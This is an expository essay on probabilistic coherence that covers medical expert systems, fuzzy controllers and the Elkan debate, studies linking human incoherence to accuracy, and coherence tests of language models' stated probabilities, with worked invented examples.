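
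### Several diseases at once

A program that assumes a single disease is well suited to diagnosing lymph node diseases. Heckerman (2023) explains in *Heckerthoughts* that a patient can have two of these diseases, but they almost always occupy separate places, and a pathologist can easily tell them apart. In internal medicine, however, a patient may have heart failure, an infection and a kidney disease at once, all contributing to the same symptoms.

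When several causes could explain an observed effect, evidence for one makes the others less likely, as with the burglary and the earthquake in Heckerman's alarm example. A scheme that updates each cause separately ignores this dependence.

A small invented case shows how large this error can become. Diseases A and B are independent, and each has a probability of 0.1. Each disease causes each of four symptoms with a probability of 0.9, and nothing else causes them. The patient has all four symptoms, and then a laboratory test proves that A is present.

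The correct calculation here uses a noisy-OR model, in which each disease present has its own chance of causing a symptom, and the symptom is absent only if none of them causes it. The table compares this calculation with a scheme that uses the evidence to weigh each disease against its absence, as MYCIN's combining rule does, and with simple Bayes, which assumes that the patient has exactly one disease.

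| | Noisy-OR | Each disease separately | Simple Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B after four symptoms | 0.54 each | 0.999 each | 0.50 each |
| B after the test proves A | 0.14 | 0.999 | 0 |

The separate scheme goes wrong because it treats the four symptoms as independent among patients without B. Most patients without B who have one of the symptoms have A, so they usually have the other three too. The scheme counts each symptom as new evidence for B, then does not adjust for finding A, which accounts for all four. Simple Bayes makes the opposite mistake and excludes B, although one such patient in seven has both diseases.

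Probabilities of 0.999 for each of two diseases do not look incoherent if a patient can have both. They conflict with the probabilities that the program started from, but a check of the output alone would not detect this. Whether the conflict matters depends on the threshold for treatment. A physician who treats B above a probability of 0.1 is right to treat it under either the program's figure or the one implied by its starting probabilities. If a miss and a false alarm each have a loss of 1, treating B has a regret of 0.72.

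Two studies based on Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a diagnostic system for internal medicine, show when this fault becomes visible. QMR covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings and ranks diseases with its own scoring scheme. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared it with a noisy-OR version on 23 teaching cases, each with a single disease. They found no significant difference in how high the two programs ranked the correct disease, the only measure they used. They could have missed a modest difference with so few cases, and they could not use QMR's interactive features, but the older scoring scheme did not fail in any obvious way.

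A later study, *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993), used harder cases and examined the probabilities themselves. It took 20 published cases with diagnoses that pathologists had established at autopsy. Eleven of the patients had more than one disease. The study compared three models that used the same probabilities from the QMR knowledge base and differed only in their assumptions: the noisy-OR model, simple Bayes, and a model that updates each disease separately. Heckerman and Shwe describe the third model as equivalent in form to both MYCIN's combining rule and QMR's scoring scheme.

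In the first case, a patient with four diseases and 51 positive findings, the noisy-OR model gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR model ranked highest, the model equivalent to MYCIN's rule put 43 above 0.5, and simple Bayes put none. Across the cases, the MYCIN-equivalent model gave overestimates and simple Bayes gave underestimates, relative to noisy-OR. Heckerman and Shwe had expected the direction of these errors but were surprised by their size.

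The noisy-OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall, but it was far from reliable. In three cases with a single disease, it ranked the correct one 74th, 116th and 212th. In two other cases, simple Bayes came closer because its assumption of a single disease was true. What an autopsy finds also may not be the most reasonable conclusion from the evidence the programs had. The coherent calculation was also slow, taking up to three hours per case on a desktop computer of the time, while each of the other models needed less than a second.

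### What changed between the tasks

| | MYCIN | Pathfinder (1988) | Internal medicine (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival schemes with the same knowledge | none | three | three |
| What the researchers judged | the drugs | the top diagnosis | the probability of each disease |
| Diseases per patient | one infection to treat | one | often several |
| Result for MYCIN-like arithmetic | as good as specialists | no extra loss compared with simple Bayes | far too many probable diseases |

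The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Nathwani also saw a difference between the schemes' probabilities in Pathfinder, and it disappeared only when Heckerman converted the probabilities into diagnoses. Heckerman and Shwe did not convert theirs, so they did not establish how many patients would have received the wrong treatment.

However, the number of diseases itself matters, because allowing more than one removes a safeguard. When only one disease can be present, a program can divide all its numbers by their total, so each disease can gain only at the expense of the others. This is a crude substitute for the missing competition between causes. When diseases can occur together, their probabilities need not add up to 1, so the program cannot rescale them this way and the separate overestimates go uncorrected.

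A ranking is also less useful when a patient has several diseases. The physician then needs to know how many of the top-ranked diseases the patient has, as well as which comes first, and for that she has to rely on the size of the numbers. If she treated every disease above 0.5 in the patient with 51 findings, she would treat five under the noisy-OR model and at least 43 under the model equivalent to MYCIN's rule.

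## Fuzzy controllers in use

The medical expert systems gave their advice once and never measured what happened to the patient. A controller, such as a thermostat, decides again every few seconds or minutes and measures the result each time. Controllers built from fuzzy rules are the best-known practical success of arithmetic that breaks the laws of probability when applied to uncertain facts. *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) mentions the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord and a Matsushita camcorder that steadies its picture. Whether such products are evidence about reasoning under uncertainty depends on what their rules do.

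### Four rules for a heater

An invented controller sets the power of an electric heater every ten minutes and aims for 20°C. It measures the temperature and how much it has changed since the last reading, then converts both into degrees of membership:

- "Cold" is 1 at 16°C or below and falls evenly to 0 at 20°C.
- "Comfortable" is 1 at 20°C and falls evenly to 0 at 16°C and at 24°C.
- "Warm" is 0 at 20°C or below and climbs evenly to 1 at 24°C.
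- "Rising" is 0 if the temperature has not gone up and reaches 1 if it has gone up by a degree or more.

The controller has four rules. If the room is cold and its temperature is not rising, the controller sets the heater to high power (100%). If the room is cold and its temperature is rising, it sets the heater to medium (50%). If the room is comfortable, it sets the heater to medium. If the room is warm, it switches the heater off.

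Suppose the thermometer shows 17°C, up 0.4 degrees. The room is cold to degree 0.75, comfortable to 0.25, rising to 0.4 and not rising to 0.6. "And" takes the minimum, so the first rule applies to degree 0.6 and the second to 0.4. The second and third rules both recommend medium power, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.25, and the controller keeps the maximum, 0.4. It then averages the recommendations, weighted by strength:

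(0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 80%

Engineers call this last step defuzzification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that the outputs, too, can be fuzzy sets in the scheme named after Abe Mamdani, who began building fuzzy controllers in the early 1970s. Using fixed power levels instead keeps the calculations short.

The controller treats its reading of 17°C as exact, and 0.75 is how well the word "cold" fits that temperature. These degrees of fit are weights for blending the rules' outputs, and none of them measures doubt about a fact. When the temperature is steady, the blended output is 50% plus 12.5 percentage points for each degree below 20°C, which an ordinary proportional controller would produce without fuzzy logic.

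### What the next reading corrects

To see how much the combination rule matters, suppose it is 0°C outside, the room loses a tenth of its temperature every ten minutes, and full power adds 4 degrees in the same time. Half power then holds the room at 20°C.

The first change replaces the minimum with multiplication and the maximum with addition. When the room is at 17°C and rising by 0.4, this lowers the power from 80% to 72.5%, and ten minutes later the room is at 18.2°C instead of 18.5°C. Both versions end up at 20°C, because only the rule for "comfortable" applies there and there is nothing to combine.

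A much worse mistake is to use the maximum for "and". The rule for "cold and not rising" then applies fully whenever the temperature is steady, even in a hot room. At a steady 20°C, the controller sets 75% power instead of 50%. A timer that held the heater at 75% would warm the room to 30°C. With feedback, the "off" rule gains weight as the room warms, and the temperature settles at 22.9°C. The engineer notices the room is too warm and lowers the two power settings, from 100% to 70% and from 50% to 30%.

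| Rule for "and" | Power at a steady 20°C | Final temperature | After 40 minutes, starting from 16°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 50% | 20.0°C | 19.8°C |
| Maximum | 75% | 22.9°C | 19.8°C |
| Maximum, retuned | 50% | 20.0°C | 17.4°C |

Feedback removed about 70% of the error in the final temperature, and tuning removed the rest. But the retuned controller warms a cold room very slowly because it starts at half power instead of full power like the original. As in the earlier tuning experiments with MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, adjusting the numbers could not remove every fault in the structure.

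This protection depends on frequent readings and on mistakes that do little harm and can be reversed. A physician who chooses one drug for meningitis may learn of a mistake only when it is too late. Feedback also cannot correct bad evidence. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too low, the original controller settles at 22.5°C even though every calculation is correct. Deciding how far to trust the thermometer is a problem of uncertainty that the controller does not handle.

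### Elkan's explanation

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought that fuzzy controllers succeeded for reasons other than their logic. He found that nearly all those in use shared five features. They had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. No rule used another rule's conclusion as a premise. The rules linked sensor readings directly to settings, without a causal model of the machine. Engineers or learning programs tuned the numbers. Finally, the controllers used fuzzy operators, usually the minimum and maximum.

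Elkan attributes the controllers' success to the first four features. Together they make it possible to work out which part of a system to change from its overall performance alone. With few rules and no chains of inference, a change has a local effect. Repeated trials supply plenty of observations, and because the parameters are continuous, a small adjustment makes a small difference. If this explanation is right, other rule-based schemes with tunable numbers should work as well, and Elkan notes that researchers had already used one to control a simulated spacecraft.

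Elkan contrasted fuzzy controllers with expert systems. He searched the abstracts in two databases, which held over 1.3 million papers from 1988 onwards, and found no report of an expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. At a 1993 conference, builders described 16 expert systems that were in use. Three of these used fuzzy logic, but only to classify the inputs, and drew their conclusions by other methods.

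*IEEE Expert* printed fifteen replies with Elkan's article, some of which named counterexamples. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, pointed to Cadiag-2, a large medical diagnosis system, and to a system for trading securities. Elkan answered that Cadiag-2 was still in clinical trials, that published work described the trading system only as tested, and that most of the other examples were prototypes or programming tools. He had been unable to obtain two of the papers he was referred to. The exchange suggests that such systems were rarely in use in 1994, but it doesn't show that they were impossible. The lack of published systems is also weak evidence about how well they would perform, because builders may have avoided them for other reasons.

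Defenders also credited fuzzy sets with keeping the number of rules small. Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center pointed out that each fuzzy rule covers a wide range of readings and that the controller fills in the values between rules. This is an advantage over rules with sharp boundaries, which would make the heater jump between settings. But as Elkan replied, the controller blends only neighboring rules, and the number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With three words for each input, two inputs give 9 combinations and six give 729. The advantage comes from graded categories, and the heater keeps it when multiplication replaces the minimum.

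### The theorem

Elkan also had a mathematical objection to fuzzy logic. Take the usual rules: "A and B" gets the smaller of the two values, "A or B" the larger, and "not A" gets 1 minus the value of A. Now add the requirement that logically equivalent sentences get equal values. Elkan considered two sentences that are equivalent in ordinary logic, since both amount to "if A, then B":

- not (A and not B)
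- B or (not A and not B)

He proved that if fuzzy logic treats these two forms as equivalent for all sentences, then any two sentences must have either equal values or values that add up to 1.

Let a and b be the values of A and B. The first form has the value max(1 − a, b), and the second has max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)). If a < b ≤ 0.5, the first equals 1 − a and the second equals 1 − b. For example, a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 give 0.8 and 0.6. Since the two forms must have equal values, no pair of sentences can have a < b ≤ 0.5. Repeating the argument with A and B swapped, or with either replaced by its negation, rules out every other case except a = b and a = 1 − b.

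A plainly false sentence has the value 0, so every other sentence must then have the value 0 or 1. A room could no longer be cold to degree 0.75, and fuzzy logic would become ordinary true-or-false logic.

Most of the replies accepted Elkan's calculation but rejected his requirement that classically equivalent statements be equally true. Zadeh showed that the second form equals "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". It therefore contains the law of excluded middle, under which "B or not B" is always fully true, and fuzzy logic omits that law by design. If "tall" is true of a 1.75-metre man to degree 0.5, so is "not tall", and the maximum rule gives "tall or not tall" a degree of 0.5 as well. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets wrote that no author in the field had seriously considered requiring classical equivalence. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, later gave much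 simpler proofs and used them to argue that Elkan's claims about fuzzy logic were unwarranted.

This reply refutes the claim of collapse. The first version of *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan 1993) described the collapsing system as "apparently reasonable", and the 1994 version states the equivalence as an explicit condition of the theorem. But a programmer who simplifies fuzzy rules by the laws of ordinary logic may still change what the rules do. Safe changes include reordering conditions, removing double negations and turning "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B". Swapping the two forms in the theorem looks just as harmless but is not safe. The four-rule heater avoids the problem because nobody needs to rewrite its rules.

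### Degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty

A deeper reply is that fuzzy logic and probability measure different things. According to Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?*, probability measures how likely a statement is to be correct, while fuzzy logic measures the degree to which it is correct. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, argue that only degrees of truth can be computed for a sentence from those of its parts.

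The probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B are related, not only on their individual probabilities. If two statements each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both are true is 0.5 when they are the same statement and 0 when one negates the other. A formula that uses only the two individual probabilities can't return both answers.

The minimum rule can be a reasonable convention for degrees of truth. A man who is tall to degree 0.5 is a borderline case, and it isn't absurd to say that "tall and not tall" fits him to degree 0.5. The same calculation is absurd for uncertain facts, as in the earlier meningitis example. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel made this point with a passenger who may have died in a plane crash, since the rule can give 0.5 to "both dead and alive".

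Dubois and Prade's preferred tool for uncertainty, possibility theory, avoids this error. With no information, "alive" and "dead" are both fully possible, so each gets 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two values, but the two values don't determine the possibility of "A and B", which can be anything up to the smaller one and here is 0. *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality* examines a scheme that comes close to calculating everything from the parts, and finds that it can express too little. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces the whole controversy to confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth.

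Elkan added to the confusion with an example in which a melon counts as a watermelon if it is red inside and green outside. The evidence for red has a strength of 0.5 and the evidence for green 0.8, so the minimum rule gives "watermelon" 0.5. Elkan thought the value should be higher because the two findings reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets correctly replied that probability theory would not allow a higher value either, since "red and green" can't be more probable than "red". If a green skin makes red flesh more likely, the 0.5 for "red" should reflect that before the two strengths are combined.

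Ronald Yager, another defender, offered a different operator for the watermelon. Two findings above its neutral value strengthen each other, and two below it weaken each other. MYCIN's revised combining rule works the same way, with 0 as the neutral value. Such an operator might give the answer Elkan wanted, but it would have the same weakness as certainty factors, because it combines findings whether or not they are independent.

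Elkan doubted that the line between truth and uncertainty is always clear. He suggested that the degree to which 1.80 metres is "tall" might be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. If so, the minimum rule has no special justification even for vague words. When 60% of people would call a man tall and 60% would call him strong, anywhere from 20% to 60% could call him both. Elkan's objection makes it harder to say what the degrees mean, but it doesn't make the minimum rule valid for uncertain facts.

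The two-statement argument gives some reason to think Dubois and Prade are right. If they are, their reply defends fuzzy logic but also makes the controllers irrelevant to the dispute about uncertainty. The heater's success then does not support MYCIN, which took minimums over facts that were true or false but unknown.

### Controllers and expert systems

Elkan's paradox depends on a distinction between controllers and expert systems, which the philosopher Phil Serchuk calls unfounded in *Elkan’s ‘Paradox’ and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*. History gives him some support, since *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* counts early fuzzy process controllers among the breakthroughs in expert systems. Berenji had already described controllers with several levels, such as one for a helicopter, in which the results of one set of rules feed the next. He added that a two-step chain, "if A, then if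 B, then C", can be rewritten as the single rule "if A and B, then C", so the length of a chain is a poor measure of a system's complexity.

Elkan reserves "expert system" for programs that apply a large body of knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling, so his definitions don't clearly classify a multi-level robot controller, which falls somewhere between such a program and a thermostat. But the heater was protected by exact inputs, frequent feedback and repeated tuning, and a diagnostic program with all three would be protected too, whatever it was called. Serchuk himself says that rejecting Elkan's paradox does not justify using fuzzy logic, and that its supporters still need a positive argument for using it to model vagueness and uncertainty.

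### Comparisons with other controllers

The two sides largely agreed that the success of fuzzy control is not strong evidence for fuzzy logic as a theory of inference. Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense, as a system of logical inference, plays a very minor role in fuzzy control. Mamdani, whose work had started the field, denied that applications can confirm a theory at all. Engineers add whatever fixes they need, such as defuzzification, and their knowledge of the machine contributes to the result. He compared this to logic circuits, whose success does not prove that George Boole correctly described human thought. Mamdani credited fuzzy control with the practical advantage of letting an engineer adjust the response in one region of operation, whereas retuning a conventional controller changes it everywhere.

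A product that works well in a million homes shows that its controller is good enough. Showing that the fuzzy rules made the difference requires a comparison with another controller on the same machine, and the result depends partly on which controller is chosen. *What's All This Fuzzy Logic Stuff, Anyhow?*, a column in the trade magazine Electronic Design, says that a fuzzy power controller might outperform an old control chip, but that plenty of other modern controllers would too. It concedes that fuzzy control may help where nobody knows how to control a system, and that engineers might then learn from watching the fuzzy controller.

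Elkan cites one comparison in favour of fuzzy control, a 1992 conference paper by Burkhardt and Bonissone on generating and tuning fuzzy rules automatically. He reports that a fuzzy controller overshot its target less and settled faster than a conventional one, but gives no figures. The result is evidence that a tuned fuzzy controller can perform better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fuzzy operators rather than the rules and the tuning.

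Separating them would require comparing two controllers with the same sensors, rules and tuning effort, one using the minimum and maximum and the other using different operators. In the invented heater, switching to multiplication and addition changes the temperature after ten minutes by 0.3 degrees but leaves the final temperature the same. The choice of operators might matter more in a machine that gets fewer readings or is more often in states where several rules partly apply.

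## Incoherence and accuracy in human judgment

People break the axioms of probability too, as in the famous conjunction fallacy, where someone judges "A and B" more probable than A alone. Psychologists have documented such errors for decades, but they have much less evidence on whether people with incoherent beliefs judge or decide worse than other people.

### The search for losses

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), contrast coherence with correspondence, which is how well beliefs and choices fit the world. Someone who gives 99% to "HIV does not cause AIDS" and 1% to "it does" is coherent. A similar belief within the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9% to "HIV causes AIDS" and 1% to "it does not" is incoherent, but would have started the treatment programme.

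To find out whether incoherence harms people in practice, the three psychologists searched the research literature. They found 107 articles on money pumps, in which a person with circular preferences pays again and again to swap one option for another. None described a real person who had lost money this way. Another 1,036 articles dealt mostly with preference reversals, in which a person chooses lottery A over lottery B but puts a higher price on B. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people money when someone traded against them. In one of the four, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of such trading.

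They also asked about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look. Its participants placed bets that violated the conjunction rule, but the bets were hypothetical.

This is weak evidence that incoherence is harmless. Arkes and colleagues themselves point out that failing to find harm does not show there is none, and hardly any of the studies had tried to measure it. In the few that did, people learned to avoid reversals when they kept losing money, which suggests that the reversals were costly at first. A physician whose patients go home after treatment may never get such clear feedback. Most of the search also concerned preferences, so it bears only indirectly on probabilities.

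Their argument that full coherence is out of reach is stronger. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which make 4,498,500 pairs to check for consistency. They say this would take over six years of eight-hour days at one second per pair, but it would take about 156 such days. Checking pairs also isn't enough, because the physician who gave 0.5 to *Pseudomonas*, 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.7 to "one or the other" would pass every pairwise check.

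Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, to estimate probabilities about prostate cancer and the PSA blood test that screens for it. The consistency of each person's estimates under Bayes' theorem had about zero correlation with their accuracy against the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs also did not explain whether they had taken the test. If beliefs did not affect that decision, the study could hardly have detected harm from incoherent beliefs.

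### Weighting forecasters by coherence

Forecasting researchers have used incoherence as a warning that a person may not know the answer. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves and skip questions. Simple averaging works properly only when every expert answers every question coherently. The method instead finds the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the answers the experts gave, a principle that *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls "minimal mutilation". It improved group forecasts about sports and the economy.

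Later work separates two ways of using coherence. Correction moves each person's answers to the nearest coherent values, which always lowers the squared penalty if the answers were incoherent. Weighting gives more influence to people whose answers needed less correction, but no theorem guarantees that this helps.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) gave 58 psychology students 60 general-knowledge topics, each with four related statements to rate for probability. For the topic of the first man on the moon, the statements were that it was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The most effective measure of incoherence left out the second statement and used the rule that the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin must add up to the probability for "either".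 A student's incoherence was the distance from the three answers to the nearest set of probabilities that obeys this rule.

The table applies the measure to four invented students. The weight is e^(−10 × distance), a version of the formula from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, a 2011 study of US presidential election forecasts.

| Student | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Distance | Weight |
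|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half remembers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Has no idea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Is sure it was Aldrin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After correction, the first three students together give Armstrong a probability of 0.71 with equal weights and 0.94 with coherence weights. Weighting works here because a student who knows the facts is coherent without trying. When the fourth student is included, the probabilities are 0.53 and 0.52, and weighting no longer helps, because a confidently mistaken student is as coherent as one who knows the facts.

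In *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the real students' answers. They corrected all the answers before comparing weighted with unweighted averages, so any difference came from the weighting alone. In the best case, weighting reduced the mean absolute error by 21.4%. Groups of about ten got most of the benefit.

Weighting helped more when the students saw related statements far apart than when they saw them one after another. A student who sees the statements together can make the numbers add up without knowing who walked on the moon. Collins and colleagues also weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, which gave small gains when the statements were far apart and almost none when they were together. Incoherence on a question is therefore a useful sign that someone doesn't know that answer, but a poor guide to how much they know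 in general.

The size of the 21.4% gain depends on the measure. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, so a group can lower it by being overconfident. Part of the gain may come from overconfidence, since Collins and colleagues note that their strongest weights often pushed the average towards people who were both coherent and certain. Overconfidence probably doesn't explain all of it, because Karvetski and colleagues had scored the same students with the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, and also reported an advantage for weighting.

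Collins and colleagues found a larger gain, up to 38.0%, in data from 2,858 people who had estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics about their genes. The correct answers followed from Bayes' theorem, so the task was largely a test of coherence. Even so, some of the larger groups did slightly worse with the strongest weights. Four people had answered 0.5 to everything, which happened to be coherent, and a group of 100 was more likely than a group of 25 to include one of them.

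Correction can also improve accuracy substantially when people's answers are far from coherent. *Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy* reports that the mean absolute error of analysts' probabilities fell by 61% after researchers corrected the answers and then combined them across analysts. Part of that reduction came from combining the answers, so correction alone achieved less.

### Estimates from a few mental samples

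In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but each student's answers were close to a coherent set of probabilities. One would expect this pattern if people estimate probabilities from a handful of cases they remember or imagine.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, turn this idea into a model. A person draws N cases from memory or imagination, counts the number S in which the event happens, and reports

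(S + β) / (N + 2β)

β stands for what the person assumes before drawing any cases. If β is 1, the person starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone who then remembers a single throw at a coconut, which hit, estimates the chance of a hit at 2/3. The plain frequency would be 1, an extreme conclusion to draw from one throw.

Suppose a physician recalls ten similar patients, of whom five had disease A, three had B and two had C. If she considers each disease separately with β = 1, she gives A a probability of 6/12 = 0.50, B 4/12 = 0.33 and C 3/12 = 0.25. Each answer is a correct Bayesian estimate for a yes-or-no question, but together they add to 1.08. The formula moves every answer towards one half, and three mutually exclusive diseases cannot all have a probability near one half. With two diseases, the adjustments cancel and the total is exactly 1. With ten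 diseases, the total would be 1.67.

The next table shows the expected squared error, summed over the three diseases, if their correct probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the physician uses the same recalled patients for all three questions.

| Patients recalled | Plain frequencies | Bayesian sampler | Bayesian sampler, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.127 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.044 |

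The sampler's answers are incoherent but more accurate than the plain frequencies, which are coherent and have the largest errors. Correcting the incoherence makes the sampler's answers more accurate still. The physician is right to allow for her small sample, but her estimates would be more accurate if she also took into account that the diseases exclude one another.

The same pull is harmful for rare events. With ten recalled patients, the lowest probability the formula can give is 1/12, or 0.083. If the correct probability of a disease is 0.01 and the threshold for treatment is 0.05, the physician will treat everyone. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a miss, the regret from treating everyone is 0.8 per patient.

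A rival theory, probability theory plus noise, attributes the pull to memory errors. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people report plain frequencies but misread each remembered case with probability d, counting a hit as a miss or vice versa. If the correct probability is p, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d. When d equals β/(N + 2β), which is 1/12 for the physician, both theories predict the same average answers for simple events.

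They can differ on conditional probabilities. By the laws of probability, the chance of an icy day must equal

P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty)

The noise theory predicts that people's average answers will satisfy this equation. For closely related events, the Bayesian sampler predicts that the sum will be too large if the events are rare and too small if they are common, as with "normal" and "typical" weather. For example, if icy and frosty days each have a probability of 0.1 and days that are both have a probability of 0.08, a sample the same size as the physicians' gives 0.17 for "icy" but 0.21 for the sum.

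Zhu, Sanborn and Chater put such questions to 59 students. Seven of eight tests of this kind gave results significantly different from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 students, and the noise theory best fitted those of 18. But the two theories fitted the students' individual answers about equally well if the model could use large samples, and a modified noise theory could predict the same averages. The evidence that judgments are pulled towards one half is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of the pull.

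### Poker players and the missing correlation

If some people draw more mental samples than others, they should be both more coherent and more accurate. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) looked for this link among 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts. They asked, for example, how many of 1,000 three-card deals would contain one, two or three suits. The correct answers are about 52, 551 and 398. They measured incoherence as the gap between 1,000 and the sum of a person's three answers.

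Correct answers are always coherent, so scoring coherence and accuracy on the same answers can create a correlation automatically. The poker study avoided this by comparing each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 of 30 such comparisons for novices, 16 of 30 for amateurs and 27 of 30 for experts, and it was never significantly negative. The experts were more coherent and more accurate than the others, but differences in recent poker experience explained almost none of the correlation within each group.

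Zhu, Newall and colleagues then used the Bayesian sampler to simulate the study of economists. The model predicted a correlation of only 0.086, which a study of that size would have a 21% chance of detecting. The null result is therefore weak evidence that no link exists. But even if the model is right, differences in coherence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, so coherence was nearly useless for identifying the well-informed economists.

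They also re-examined a 1994 study in which 35 students forecast snooker matches. The study had found positive correlations between coherence and accuracy, but on two of its three measures of coherence, simulated students who answered at random also produced a positive correlation.

### Separating incoherence from ignorance

A correlation across people cannot show how much harm incoherence does, because incoherent people may also know less. In the three-disease example, a physician who recalls one patient gives probabilities that add up to 1.33 and has an expected error of 0.127. A physician who recalls ten patients gives probabilities that add up to 1.08 and has an expected error of 0.047. Correcting the first physician's probabilities so that they add up to 1 lowers her expected error only to 0.090, which removes less than half of the difference between the two. The remaining difference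 comes from her having recalled fewer patients.

Superforecasters, the most accurate 2% in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. But they also have above-average intelligence and more motivation, so coherence may not explain their accuracy. Incoherence can also correlate with better results. Arkes and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 800 people in which those whose choices were inconsistent over time earned more on average, though this does not show that inconsistency raised their earnings.

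A missing correlation between coherence and accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Medical training might give a doctor a more accurate picture of the risks without increasing the number of cases she recalls for each question. She would become more accurate but no more coherent, and correcting her answers would still help.

Correcting a person's answers comes closer to isolating the effect of incoherence, because the person's knowledge stays the same. To measure the harm to decisions, researchers would also need to compare the losses from choices based on the original and the corrected probabilities. For mild incoherence, the difference could easily be zero. Correction lowers the second physician's probability for disease C from 0.25 to 0.22, so it changes the treatment for C only if the treatment threshold lies between those two numbers.

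## Coherence tests of language models' stated probabilities

Language models are easier than people to test for coherence. A researcher can ask related questions in separate prompts that leave out the earlier answers, so the model cannot adjust later answers to fit them. The researcher can also repeat or reword a question as often as the budget allows.

### How the tests work

The common tests compare a claim with its negation, a conjunction with one of its parts, or a whole with its cases. With invented answers, they work like this:

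| Questions, each in its own prompt | Rule | Answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant will close; it will not close | The two add up to 1 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The plant will close and the mayor will resign; the mayor will resign | The conjunction is no more probable than its part | 0.25, 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The plant will close; orders will fall; it will close if they fall; it will close if they don't | The direct answer equals the weighted average over the two cases | 0.50 directly, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 from the cases | 0.06 |

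The rule in the last row is the law of total probability, the same rule as in the earlier example of icy and frosty days.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, adapted such tests from psychology. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025. They combined these probabilities into sums that would equal zero if they were coherent. As with people, the sums were further from zero the more their positive terms outnumbered their negative ones. Estimates biased towards one half would produce this pattern, which Zhu and Griffiths link to the Bayesian sampler. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

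The pattern by itself is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because a model that answered 0.5 to every question would also show it. For that model, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals 0, while P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) equals 0.5.

Forecasting gave researchers a practical reason for such tests, because nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028, but anyone can check whether it contradicts another forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks for this purpose. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a certain kind of market. If a model gives a to a claim and b to its negation, the profit is

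−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a model answers 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to its negation, its violation score is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the limit for passing. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. It failed almost as often (56%) when the two questions were paraphrases of each other.

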